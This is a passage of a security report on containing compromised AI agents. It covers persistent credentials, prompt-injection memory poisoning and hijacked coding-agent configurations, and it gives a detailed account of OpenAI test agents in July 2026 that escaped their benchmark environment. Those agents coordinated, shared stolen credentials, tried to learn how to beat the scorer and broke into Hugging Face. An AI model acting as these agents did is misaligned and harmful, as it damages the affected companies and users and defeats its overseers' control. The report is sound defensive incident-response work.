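To close the path, the team has to remove the firewall rule or cut the host off from the network. Some firewalls apply a changed rule only to new connections, so the team should also end any open ones. Either step also stops every other program on the host from reaching the file store.

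### Why older services trust the network

*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), a NIST publication, sets out seven principles for deciding who may use a company's systems. One is that "network location alone does not imply trust". A request from inside the company's network has to meet the same security requirements as one from outside.

Older internal services often fail this test because their designers relied on a firewall around the whole network. Rose and colleagues compare that design to an airport, where passengers pass one security checkpoint and are then trusted throughout the boarding area. Like the checkpoint, the firewall can't apply rules beyond the point where it stands, so an intruder who gets past it can move from one system to the next.

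An AI agent weakens this design further because it works inside the trusted area and reads text from outsiders. A supplier's email can pass through the firewall as ordinary mail. If the email contains a planted instruction, the agent may follow it from a network address that the file store accepts.

Adding a login to an old service is often difficult because the software may not support one, and every program that uses the service would need an account and a code change. Rose and colleagues expect most organisations to run a mixture of old and new designs while they modernise. NIST later worked with 24 collaborators on *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*, a guide with example implementations.

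A company can also leave the old service unchanged and put a gateway in front of it. The gateway authenticates each caller, checks its permissions and forwards the requests it accepts, while the firewall blocks every other route to the service. If the file store had a gateway, the invoice agent would need an identity to read past invoices. The team could then disable that identity and end the agent's connection without cutting off the whole host. The gateway should sit close to the store, since anything behind the gateway can still connect without a check.

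Zero trust policies can still consider the caller's network address, along with its identity, the time, the condition of its machine and its past behaviour. An agent that follows a planted instruction may pass all of these checks if its requests look like its normal work.

### Credentials that the host supplies

The cloud role (path 5) does use credentials, but nobody has to give them to the agent. According to AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata*, an application on a virtual machine can fetch the role's temporary credentials from the instance metadata, data that AWS makes available inside the machine. AWS automatically makes new credentials available at least five minutes before the old ones expire.

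A compromised process can therefore fetch a replacement for a credential the team has just blocked. Suppose the host's current credentials expire at 14:00, and the team cuts off the role's existing sessions at 10:05. AWS sets the cut-off about 30 seconds ahead to give the change time to spread. The agent's requests to cloud storage then fail, so a team that tested the path at 10:10 would record it as closed. By 13:55, however, the host has new credentials, issued after the cut-off, and the agent's requests succeed again.

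Removing a role from a host may also not take effect immediately. On AWS, a machine receives its role through a container called an instance profile. Uptycs, a cloud security vendor, found in its own tests that a machine could use a role's credentials for up to six hours after someone removed the role from the profile. When the testers replaced the role with a different one, the old credentials kept working for up to 54 minutes. During that time, the AWS console and the command-line tool on the machine showed different roles, so an administrator could see the new role while the agent still used the old one. Stopping and starting the machine refreshed the credentials, but rebooting it did not. AWS may have changed this behaviour since, so a company should test it on its own machines.

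Changing the permissions of the role itself is more reliable. AWS states that a policy denying all actions also affects credentials issued before the change.

| Action at 10:05 | Credentials already on the host | Credentials issued later |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off existing sessions | Stop working within about a minute | Work normally |
| Remove the role from the instance profile | May work until 16:05 | The host should receive none |
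| Swap in a different role | May work until 10:59 | Carry the new role's permissions |
| Deny all actions to the role | Stop working once the change spreads | Stay blocked while the policy is in place |
| Stop the host | Copies taken elsewhere work until they expire | The host receives none |

Denying all actions to the role also stops every other program that uses it, on any host. If the team later removes the deny policy, unexpired credentials copied from the host will work again unless a session cut-off also covers them.

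The policy doesn't affect one further set of credentials, which belong to the machine's instance identity role. AWS's *IAM roles for Amazon EC2* explains that every machine receives this role at launch and that the role identifies it to certain AWS services. The credentials are present even if the company uses none of those services, and no identity or resource policy applies to them. They may be of little use to an intruder at the invoice company, but the team has to shut down the host to stop it supplying them.

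To close path 5, the team should deny all actions to the old role and stop the host. The replacement host should have a new role that permits access only to the storage the agent needs. If nothing else runs on that host, a future team can shut it down without stopping unrelated work.

### Connections, jobs and processes already running

Opening a database connection takes time, so programs often keep several open and reuse them for hours or days. AWS's password rotation leaves these connections open, according to its *Lambda function rotation strategies*. If the team changes the supplier database's password at 10:20, the tool server in path 4 can keep answering the agent's queries through a connection it opened earlier that morning. A database administrator has to end the account's sessions to close this path.

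Rotation can also leave the old password valid. For applications that need high availability, AWS offers a method that keeps two database accounts with the same permissions and changes the password of only one at each rotation. Programs switch to the account with the new password, but the other account's password still works. A stolen password can therefore keep working until the second rotation after the theft. If the company rotates every 30 days, a thief could use it for up to 60. During an incident, the team should change both passwords.

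Jobs the agent created can still run after its login is revoked and its process is stopped. Suppose the agent told the accounting service to pay a supplier on Friday. If the service checks the agent's permission only when it accepts the instruction, revoking that permission later won't stop the payment. A nightly export the agent set up may run under the scheduler's own account, so disabling the agent's account won't stop it. The team has to check every queue and scheduler the agent could write to and suspend the jobs it created. Suspending the jobs instead of deleting them preserves evidence.

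A running process may hold secrets that do not appear in any file. In May 2026, attackers ran code on a build machine at TanStack, an open-source software project. VentureBeat reports that their code took a token from a process's memory and used it to publish packages directly. 84 signed packages reached the public registry even though the tests had failed and the build had skipped its publishing step. An inventory of stored keys would not normally include a token issued during a build.

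Stopping the process prevents it from using or leaking its secrets, but the team also has to revoke those secrets in case someone has copied them. If an intruder controls the host, the team has to rebuild it from a trusted image, because another program on the host may restart the process.

### Instructions that the agent reads again

A rebuilt host with new credentials can still run a compromised agent if planted instructions remain in the material the agent reads. A language model doesn't retain information between sessions on its own, so many agents save notes or summaries, which the surrounding program adds to the model's input in later sessions. Restarting the program reloads these notes, including any planted instructions in them.

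Suppose an instruction planted in an invoice made the invoice agent save a note that a supplier had moved to a new bank. The security team stops the agent, rebuilds the host, replaces every credential and restarts the agent. The agent reads the note and changes the supplier's bank details again, this time with the new credentials. The attacker regains use of the agent's access without ever having seen a password or key.

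Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much* (October 2025) demonstrated this kind of persistence with a test travel-booking chatbot built on Amazon Bedrock. After the chatbot read a malicious web page, instructions planted in the page ended up in its stored summary of the conversation. The user saw nothing unusual. In later sessions, the chatbot followed the instructions and secretly sent the user's conversation history to an outside server. Bedrock lets developers keep these summaries for up to 365 days, so an instruction could last far longer than an access token.

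The researchers had not enabled Bedrock's optional guardrails. The chatbot kept a separate memory for each user, which limited the damage to one person. Amazon responded that its guardrails protect effectively against such attacks when developers enable the relevant policy. Unit 42 regards prompt injection as an unsolved problem that such measures can only reduce. The test shows that a planted instruction can persist across sessions, but it does not show how often one would get past an agent with its protections on.

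Microsoft has also found attempts outside the laboratory. In February 2026, it reported on links in email traffic designed to make AI assistants remember a company as a trusted source or recommend it first. Over 60 days, its researchers found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies, all real businesses promoting themselves. These figures include attempts whether or not they worked. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and it could no longer reproduce some of the behaviour that others had reported earlier. But a purchasing agent with such a planted preference could favour one supplier while its logins and permissions looked normal.

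Microsoft advises users to review what their assistants remember and delete suspicious entries. For the invoice agent, deleting the note would not be enough, because the invoice it came from may still be in the mailbox or file store, where the agent could read it again the next time it looks up the supplier. The team also has to isolate that invoice and check anything the agent derived from it, such as a comment in the supplier database or a summary that another agent uses.

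### Altered configuration in coding agents

An agent's configuration can preserve a compromise even more directly, because it may specify programs that run before the model reads anything. Attackers used such programs in the Mini Shai-Hulud campaign of May 2026, which spread through open-source packages and stole developers' credentials. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) reports that the malicious packages also altered the configuration files of AI coding agents, which write and run software on a developer's machine.

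According to Sonar's *Mini Shai-Hulud targets AI coding agents*, the altered settings ran the attackers' code at the start of each session, with the agent's full permissions and without asking the user. Securonix adds that the code collected any credentials that had become available since the first infection. A developer who replaced every stolen key and then opened the coding agent could therefore have the new keys stolen too.

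According to Sonar, the code also copied the altered settings into other projects on the same machine, so cleaning only the project where the infection began could leave the others infected. Backslash Security warns that updating the package manager doesn't remove altered settings from a project that already contains them. It recommends checking every branch of the code and rebuilding affected machines from trusted images, because deleting the malicious files a team finds may not be enough. Hartman likewise advises teams to inspect the agents' configuration files as well as replace exposed credentials.

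Infinum's *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine*, a software company's account of its own response, describes a background program that checked every 60 seconds whether a stolen token still worked. If the token had stopped working, the program would have deleted everything in the developer's home directory. A team in that position has to stop the program before revoking the token.

### Restoring a known-good state

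To remove planted instructions, a team has to restore the agent's instructions, configuration, list of tool servers and saved memory to a state it has good reason to trust. Last night's backup may not qualify, since it could contain an instruction someone planted a month ago. If the team can't date the compromise, it is safer to start with an empty memory and a configuration that people have reviewed. The agent then loses useful notes too, such as which suppliers send their invoices in two parts.

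Such a restoration can take days. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) describes how the Mini Shai-Hulud campaign reached the company, which makes monitoring software, on 11 May. Staff replaced the credentials they believed the attackers had taken but missed one. On 14 May an attacker began using it to make changes under an automated account and to copy the company's code repositories.

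The security team learned of a ransom demand at 08:30 on 16 May and confirmed the compromise at 17:39. By 21:10 it had suspended all the applications connected to the company's GitHub account, which holds the company's code. The next day, staff identified and reversed the code changes made through the accounts the attacker had used. On 18 May the company froze all but critical changes, and it began to lift the freeze on 26 May. Work on a repository could resume only after staff had reviewed it and moved it to a broker that issues short-lived credentials with narrow permissions.

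Grafana Labs suspended the applications less than four hours after confirming the compromise, but it did not begin to resume normal work for about ten days. Its engineers scanned 1,200 repositories and carried out 2,300 reviews of changes in one critical repository. Mandiant, an outside security firm, later found no evidence of tampering in the company's public or production repositories, but Grafana Labs could not have known that beforehand, so the long review was still necessary.

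The invoice agent has a much smaller configuration, which one person could probably review in an afternoon. The mailbox and the file store would take longer, since they may hold years of documents from outside senders, any of which the agent could read again. The team could restart the agent with access only to new invoices and let it read older ones after someone has checked them.

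## What containment took at OpenAI and Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials on 5 July, after they took over one of its internal servers, but agents got past its controls again on 8 July. Hugging Face cut off the agents' network access on 13 July and had to replace credentials across its systems.

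Most of the public record comes from the two companies. Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July and a detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, on 27 July. OpenAI published a technical report in August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' conduct during six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three investigators did not check OpenAI's account of its response.

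The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. An internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent drove most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and many agents looked for a way to pass without solving their tasks. Hugging Face concluded that the agents came looking for the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues found that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked.

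The agents exceeded their authority without any outsider stealing a key or planting an instruction. OpenAI meant to isolate them from one another, but about 1,200 made contact, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents shared the credentials they found, so stopping the agent that had found a credential did not take it away from the others.

### OpenAI's revocation of 5 July

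The agents' containers had no direct internet access. They fetched software packages from an internal server running JFrog Artifactory, and many of them used the same credential. On 26 June, agents used this credential to obtain an administrator token and then created two administrator accounts. They also installed plugins that ran commands with the server's privileges. Revoking the shared credential at that point would have left the accounts and plugins in place.

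A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June about unusual scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. Late on 4 July the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory and caused an outage. On 5 July, eight days after the alert, responders investigating the outage found an unauthorised account, the plugins and other changes.

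Responders took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running by 01:16 UTC on 6 July. New research workloads no longer received the shared credential, and responders had blocked the vulnerable paths they knew about. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists these steps under 4 July, following a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. OpenAI's later report dates only the outage to 4 July.

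OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents again reached the public internet through the rebuilt server, which had come online less than 47 hours earlier. Later that day they resumed contact with one another through a part of the server. According to Willison, that part required no login, so there was no credential to revoke, as with the invoice company's file store.

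On 9 July the server issued agents anonymous access tokens that were valid for one year. A revocation on 5 July could not cover tokens issued four days later to unidentified callers. The agents later tried and failed to gain administrator rights with this access, so OpenAI's changes did limit them for a time.

The responders cancelled credentials, rebuilt the server and blocked the flaw they had found, which is much of what a revocation plan would normally require. But OpenAI then gave agents on the same kind of task access to the same product, which had other flaws. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand why the agents' contact with one another mattered.

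### A stolen key that still worked on 19 July

On 13 July, agents obtained the key that Artifactory used to sign administrator tokens. They used the key to forge a token that the server accepted, then used that token to list the server's users, groups and permissions.

On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left in a part of Artifactory that anyone could read. They forged a new administrator token, and the server accepted it. The material probably came from the 13 July theft, in which case the key had stayed valid for six days after it was stolen. OpenAI notes that these agents did not need to keep a hidden program running, because they could create new administrator credentials at any time.

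Stopping an agent's run therefore didn't remove the access it had gained. The new agents belonged to a separate run and got that access from files, much as a restarted agent can pick up planted instructions from its saved notes.

OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert that day, but the agents had several more hours before responders began to stop them.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 July, 12:03 | The monitoring tool reports unusual identity-related requests |
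| 14:43 | Agents use stolen cloud credentials to read 956 secrets |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of a host |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an Artifactory administrator account |
| 17:37 | Responders begin to stop the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July, 00:55 | Responders delete the administrator account |

The first attempt to stop the runs came 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. OpenAI has since introduced a rule for severe alerts from its new monitoring of models' reasoning. On-call teams are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. A similar rule on 19 July would have called for a pause at 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets.

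OpenAI also claims that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made that judgement in hindsight, and an alert alone might not have been enough, since staff received one on 27 June and let the run continue.

### How OpenAI stopped its own agents

In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. OpenAI's list of key events mentions only three of these, so a team working from such a list would have missed most of them. Responders also shut down six workloads that the agents had started and disabled 311 package repositories that the agents had used to exchange messages.

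OpenAI reinstalled the machines it knew the agents had compromised and began rebuilding the whole cluster, along with its database and storage. It first denied research workloads all outbound access and later removed Artifactory from their environment. This cut off the route that required no login, and it should also have made any remaining one-year tokens useless from inside the environment.

OpenAI could also stop the agents because it owned the machines they ran on and the models they used. It blocked ExploitGym from starting and, by 23 July, reported that it had shut down all workloads using the research model's family. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. But on 29 July, ten days after the alert, it found another version from the same family still running. To stop an agent by shutting down its model, a company needs an inventory of its models as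 well as its credentials.

Copies of credentials remained in other places after the models were shut down. The agents had stored files in an account at an outside service, and some of those files contained credentials for Hugging Face. OpenAI preserved the files as evidence and began removing the public copies, but only Hugging Face could revoke the credentials in them.

### What the agents held at Hugging Face

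Hugging Face runs its services on Kubernetes, software that distributes programs across groups of machines. Each group is called a cluster, each machine is called a node, and programs run in units called pods. The agents first obtained credentials from a production pod on 11 July. According to OpenAI, they eventually ran code on 41 production workers.

The agents moved further mainly by using credentials they found. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026), which quotes Hugging Face's timeline, divides the intrusion into twelve steps. It counts ten as reading a credential and two as creating tokens with material the agents had already read. Delinea sells identity-security products, and its count is generous, since its own step-by-step list labels only four steps as reads. But the list supports Delinea's main point that the agents rarely had to defeat a login.

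The largest loss came between 20:23 and 21:32 UTC on 11 July, when the agents read a Kubernetes secret object, a record in which a cluster stores credentials for its programs. This one held 136 keys, and anyone allowed to read it received all of them, whatever each was for. Hugging Face traces everything the agents did afterward, on 11 and 12 July, back to this object.

One of the keys could enrol devices in the company's private network. Delinea reports 181 enrolments during the campaign, although noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives 181 as the number of devices the agents reached. Cancelling such a key prevents new enrolments, but a team also has to find and remove the devices already enrolled.

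Another was the credential of an internal connector, a program that gave staff and services access to many clusters. Hugging Face had issued one credential for all of those clusters and bound the connector to the system:masters group, whose members have full administrative rights. Hugging Face wrote that "one stolen system credential was therefore cluster-admin everywhere". At 22:43 UTC the agents used the credential to become administrators of two clusters within one second.

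A team that finds such a credential shouldn't rely on narrowing the connector's roles, because the credential's power comes from membership of the group. It is safer to replace the credential, make sure every cluster rejects the old one, and give the connector a separate identity with fewer rights in each cluster. As with a shared service account, replacing the credential simultaneously affects everything that uses it.

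The two companies describe the reach of this credential differently. According to Delinea's account of the Hugging Face timeline, the agents reached most of the clusters where the connector had these rights. OpenAI reports that the agents listed about 54 clusters, gained rights equivalent to an administrator's in one and created a privileged pod in another.

The agents also took a key that Hugging Face used to sign identity tokens, so they could forge valid tokens. Delinea reports that Hugging Face replaced the key and had seen the forged tokens used only to read the agents' own private datasets. But OpenAI's report, published later, states that an agent used a forged token to download a private 731-megabyte file from a user's account.

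Some of the agents' access depended on programs as well as credentials. According to trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants*, the agents set up self-restarting pods across eleven nodes, so deleting the pods would not have stopped the agents.

| Access | What it allowed | What remains if a team cancels only the original credential |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's Kubernetes token | Creating tokens for more powerful accounts | Those tokens, valid for 24 hours |
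| Secret object with 136 keys | Reading every key in it | Every key the agents copied |
| Private-network key | Enrolling devices in the internal network | Devices already enrolled, unless someone removes them |
| Connector credential | Full administration of clusters | Pods and accounts created with it |
| Token-signing key | Making valid identity tokens | Nothing forged, once every service rejects the old key |
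| Self-restarting pods | Running commands on eleven nodes | The pods, until someone clears or rebuilds the nodes |

### How Hugging Face expelled the agents

Several of Hugging Face's security tools detected parts of the intrusion. According to noze, nobody recognized its full extent while it was under way because the system did not connect the signals or raise their priority. The security team cut the agents' network access on 13 July, and the last agent action the team recovered was at 14:14 UTC that day.

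By then the agents' activity had fallen. The Hugging Face timeline has 7,677 actions on 11 July, 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents' runs had ended by the morning of 12 July, including those of every central coordinator they identified. Agents on the message board had also found little at Hugging Face that helped them deceive the scorer. A security team watching only the number of requests could have mistaken this decline for successful containment, although many of the stolen credentials probably still worked.

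In its disclosure of 16 July, Hugging Face listed the steps it had taken:

- It closed the flaws through which the agents had entered.
- It removed the agents' programs and rebuilt the compromised nodes.
- It revoked and replaced the credentials and tokens it knew were affected.
- It began to replace other secrets as a precaution.
- It introduced stricter admission controls, the rules by which a cluster decides whether to accept a new workload.

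Hugging Face had no rule that rejected pods with privileged access to their node, so an account that could create pods could take over a machine. Replacing the account's credential with one that had the same rights would not have prevented this, but the stricter admission controls address it. Delinea reports that Hugging Face also stopped pods from fetching their node's cloud credentials, which the agents had used to move from one pod to a more powerful identity.

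The wider replacement of secrets was prudent because the team couldn't easily tell which ones the agents had taken. The agents had encoded much of what they sent out. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the exposed secrets, and the team found the rest after it worked out the encoding. If Hugging Face had replaced only the secrets from the first search, the others would have kept working.

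The investigators also had to work through about 17,600 actions. They first tried commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands. They then used GLM-5.2, which they could run on their own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, according to Hugging Face, and the stolen credentials in the logs never left the company's systems.

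Hugging Face also had to check its software for changes, because the agents had gained write access to its source code. They had opened a draft change in a private repository, but someone closed the request and deleted the branch before the change reached a release. Hugging Face found no tampering with its published packages or its public models and datasets. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that appeared to relate to the tests, according to a timeline quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face's Adrien Carreira noted in Fortune (2026) that the agent made every destructive request to the cloud in a mode that only simulates the action, so the team had less damage to repair.

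### The credentials both companies were investigating

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to find out whether the intrusion had affected its data. OpenAI had not yet connected the intrusion with its own agents.

On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files from the agents' outside storage account and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. The two companies then compared other evidence and realized they had been working on the same incident, because the same storage account and the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server appeared in Hugging Face's investigation.

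Replacing the two credentials made any copies useless, even though Hugging Face didn't know where the copies were. OpenAI doesn't say how many other Hugging Face credentials were in the files or whether any still worked.

Some of the credentials belonged to individual Hugging Face users, who had no reason to know that anyone was using them. On 10 July an agent found 14 working user tokens in a public dataset and shared them with other agents. Agents in an unrelated OpenAI project had already used six exposed Hugging Face tokens on 26 May. In its July disclosure, Hugging Face advised all its users to replace their tokens and review their recent activity.

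According to GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, OpenAI also reported on 28 July that the agents had found exposed credentials for four accounts at four public services. The agents used one account to relay traffic and store files, used another to store data, and only read from the other two. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face could replace these credentials on its own, so the account holders or the services had to do it.

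### Stopping an agent and expelling one

OpenAI still controlled the agents, although it had lost control of some of the systems they used. It could end every run without first finding the credentials, and doing so on 27 June would probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, or at least delayed it. OpenAI also had to deal with the accounts, keys and files that the agents had left behind, because a later agent could use them. Stopping the runs was the easier step, but OpenAI was slow to do it.

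Hugging Face could not shut down any of the agents because it didn't control the outside machine they worked from and didn't know who ran them until 20 July. Cutting the network connection gave the team time, but any stolen credential that worked from the public internet could have let the agents back in. So the team had to find and replace the affected credentials and rebuild the nodes before it knew who ran the agents.

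OpenAI learned of the intrusion from a public announcement three days after Hugging Face had cut the agents off. If the companies had known of each other's investigations sooner, OpenAI could have stopped the agents while they were inside Hugging Face, and Hugging Face could have told OpenAI which credentials had appeared in the attack.

### What remains unknown

OpenAI has not published how many of the 956 secrets it replaced after 19 July. The secrets included Artifactory's master keys and credentials for the sensors in OpenAI's monitoring tool, so any that weren't replaced could remain a risk long after the agents stopped. OpenAI also doesn't say whether it cancelled the one-year tokens individually or why a signing key taken on 13 July would still have worked on 19 July.

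Hugging Face's disclosure gives neither the number of secrets in the wider replacement nor a completion date. GitGuardian points out that the companies have not said how old the stolen credentials were or what access Hugging Face had meant them to have, but Delinea describes one of them, a database password, as having no expiry date. Without knowing when Hugging Face cancelled each credential, nobody outside the company can calculate how long each path stayed open.

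Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face corrected its early description of how long the intrusion lasted. The recovered campaign lasted about four and a half days, but the agents spent only about two and a half of them inside Hugging Face's systems.

No outside investigator has published a check of either company's containment work. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication and left its response out of their study. CrowdStrike, a security firm, helped OpenAI validate its main findings, but OpenAI had engaged it as an adviser. The conflicting accounts of the forged tokens and the connector's reach therefore remain unresolved.

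## How to contain a compromised agent

A compromised agent is contained when it can no longer act on any system that matters. The invoice company runs its own agent, so it can stop the program, as OpenAI eventually stopped its test runs. But other companies issued several of the agent's credentials, and copies may exist anywhere. Hugging Face had this problem. The security team therefore has to both stop the agent and close its access paths. The order of these steps affects how much damage the agent does in the meantime and how much evidence survives.

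### The order of work

This order suits a team that does not yet know what kind of compromise it faces:

1. Preserve evidence. Copy the host's memory and disk, the agent's configuration and saved notes, and the logs of its prompts and tool calls. Shutting down a machine erases its memory, which may hold tokens that are in no file. The configuration also shows many of the paths the team has to close.
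2. Stop the agent and its schedules. Suspend the agent and its sub-agents, and pause any job that would restart them or act for them later. A running agent may respond to a refused request by trying another route, so this comes before revocation.
3. Cut its network routes. Block the host's connections and remove any firewall rule that admits it to other systems. The host then can't use even those tokens that have not expired.
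4. Disable its accounts and end their sessions. This stops the identity provider from issuing new tokens. For a cloud role, deny all actions.
5. Cancel grants and keys at the services that issued them. If a tool server holds a credential, stop the server or make it refuse the agent, then change the credential and close open connections.
6. Trace derived credentials and sub-agents. A complete search has to follow the cancellations, because until then the agent can create new credentials while the team is looking for old ones.
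7. Replace every secret the agent could have read, including passwords in emails and files. Put the new secrets only on machines that the team trusts.
8. Rebuild the host from a trusted image, with instructions and saved notes that people have reviewed.
9. Restore access under a new identity with narrower permissions. Any later use of the old identity is then a warning sign.

Several people can work on steps 3 to 5 at once. The agent is contained once the team closes its last working access path, usually between steps 3 and 7. The remaining steps return the agent to service.

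### How the kind of compromise changes the order

If a thief is using an agent's stolen key on another computer, stopping the agent and isolating its host will not affect the thief. The team should first cancel the key, end any sessions opened with it and trace what the thief obtained. If nobody can cancel the key right away, the service may be able to restrict its use to the host's address until someone can. The agent can resume work with a new key once the team has confirmed that the theft did not happen on the agent's host.

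An attacker who has only planted instructions depends on the agent to act, so the team should first stop the agent and pause its queued jobs, even before copying evidence. The team also has to isolate the email or document that contained the instructions. Replacing keys can wait until the logs show whether the agent sent any to an outsider.

If an intruder controls the host, the team should cut its network connection first. Otherwise, the intruder could restart a suspended program, delete logs or read any new key that arrives on the machine. An isolated host keeps its memory, so the team can still copy it. But if the host has a program that deletes files when a token stops working, like the one Infinum described, the team has to stop that program before cutting its connection or revoking the token.

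An agent that exceeds its authority may have other runs with the same goal and access, so the team should stop them all, on every machine. Before starting a new run, the team should also find whatever the agent created, because at OpenAI a later run used a signing key that earlier agents had left behind. Kovrr, which sells software for governing AI systems, points out that there is no attacker to remove in such an incident and that the remedy is usually to change the agent's permissions.

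### The invoice agent from 10:00

The invoice team doesn't know which kind it faces. In the timeline below, a path is open as long as the agent, or anyone with a copy of its credentials, can still use it.

This example uses the same details as the earlier ones, and its times are illustrative. The last service-account token was issued at 09:40 and lasts 60 minutes. The supplier-checking sub-agent has a token that lasts until 10:50, and at 09:52 the sub-agent created an API key at a credit-reference service. The example also assumes that the mail provider's last access token stops working five minutes after someone removes the grant, and that other cancellations take up to a minute.

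| Time | Step | Paths still open afterward |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Disable the service account | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| 10:02 | Start copying the host's memory and disk, the configuration and the logs | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| 10:08 | Suspend the agent and both sub-agents | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| 10:10 | Isolate the host, remove the file store's firewall rule and end open connections | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 |
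| 10:12 | Deny all actions to the cloud role and shut down the host | 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 |
| 10:15 | Remove the mailbox grant | 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 |
| 10:20 | The last mailbox token fails; stop the tool server, change the database password and close its connections | 1, 3, 7 |
| 10:40 | The last service-account token expires | 3, 7 |
| 10:45 | Delete the accounting API key | 7 |
| 10:50 | The supplier-checking token expires | 7 |
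| 11:20 | Delete the API key at the credit-reference service | None, from 11:21 |

Disabling the service account closes none of the seven paths at first. It stops the text-extraction sub-agent, but the other sub-agent keeps path 7 open.

The team finds the accounting key by 10:15 in its copy of the agent's configuration but needs another half hour to reach the accounting service's administrator. The administrator disables the key at 10:46, compared with 13:16 in the earlier example, and suspends the payment that the agent had scheduled for Friday.

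The credit-reference key takes longest because the team has to search every service that accepted the sub-agent's token. If the team had deleted the key before 10:50, it would have had to check again afterward, since the token could have been used to create another key.

The team contains the agent at 11:21, 96 minutes after the accountant's alarm at 09:45. If planted instructions were the only cause and the agent had given no credential to anyone else, it could do nothing new after 10:08, and only Friday's payment would remain. But at 10:08 the team can't know whether this is the case, so it has to continue.

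### Speed against evidence

In this timeline, the agent can keep changing bank details for six minutes while the team copies its memory. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) from CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, recommends making forensic copies before containment. It also advises keeping the model's raw outputs, because a model may respond differently when investigators give it the same input again.

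Copying first is risky when an agent is moving money. If the team can freeze the whole machine without erasing its memory, it should do so before making the copies. The team then can't watch what the agent does next, which might have revealed another path or an intruder's address.

NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (SP 800-61 Revision 3, 2025) tells teams to weigh a quick recovery against the need to observe an attacker. Some organisations redirect attackers to an isolated environment to observe them. NIST warns that this deliberate delay can be dangerous because the attacker may gain more access or reach other systems, and it advises teams to consult their legal department first.

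Good logging removes much of the conflict. If the company continuously copies prompts, tool calls and login records to storage that the agent can't alter, the team has little left to copy before it acts. Saul (2026), who heads the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers with incidents, warns about such evidence in the slides *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*: "If not collected before the incident, it does not exist."

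Teams also have to decide how long to keep the logs, since they may learn of a breach long after it happens. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive of the security company Mitiga, reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach there. A victim that deleted its logs after 30 days would have had no record of what the agents did. The same piece advises teams to check an agent's account of its own actions against the logs of the systems it used.

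### Shutdown against outages

Saul reports that customers often improvise containment, which sometimes does more damage than the attacker. Stopping an agent halfway through a task can leave other systems in an inconsistent state. For example, the invoice agent might have entered an invoice in the accounting service but not yet filed the copy or matched the purchase order. Someone has to check the tasks that were in progress at 10:08 before staff enter any invoices by hand, so that none are paid twice.

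Several steps in the timeline also stop other work that relies on the shared service account or the tool server. Saul recommends preparing a decision tree for each part of an AI system with the people who depend on that part. The tree lists the ways to contain the part, how each would disrupt the business, and who may accept that disruption. The team can then act in the first minutes instead of looking for someone to approve an outage.

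Poor information makes outages worse. Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) warns in its framework for AI incidents that an organisation may suspend far more than it needs to if it can't see how far an incident reaches.

### Partial revocation

An intruder who sees one credential fail will realise that someone has noticed the intrusion. The invoice team disabled the service account at 10:00 while every other path was still open, so an intruder could have spent the next few minutes creating new keys or deleting logs.

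To avoid this, the team can prepare its changes first and then make them all within a few minutes. Before cancelling anything, it would write the firewall rule and the cloud policy, open the mail provider's console and get the accounting administrator on the phone. In the example, reaching that administrator takes half an hour, and the agent keeps all its access during that time. The wait makes sense only if the team can watch the agent closely and block harmful actions, for instance by holding all outgoing payments.

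The invoice team was probably right to act at once, since bank details were already changing. Suspending the agent at 10:00 would have been better than disabling the account, because it would have stopped the agent's own actions on all seven paths. An intruder with copied keys might also take longer to notice a stopped agent than a refused login.

### Checking that containment holds

The team should first test each path by making a harmless request, such as reading one test record, with the credentials in its copy of the host. The request must fail because the service rejects the credential. Requests from the isolated host all fail because it can't reach the service, even if the key still works elsewhere.

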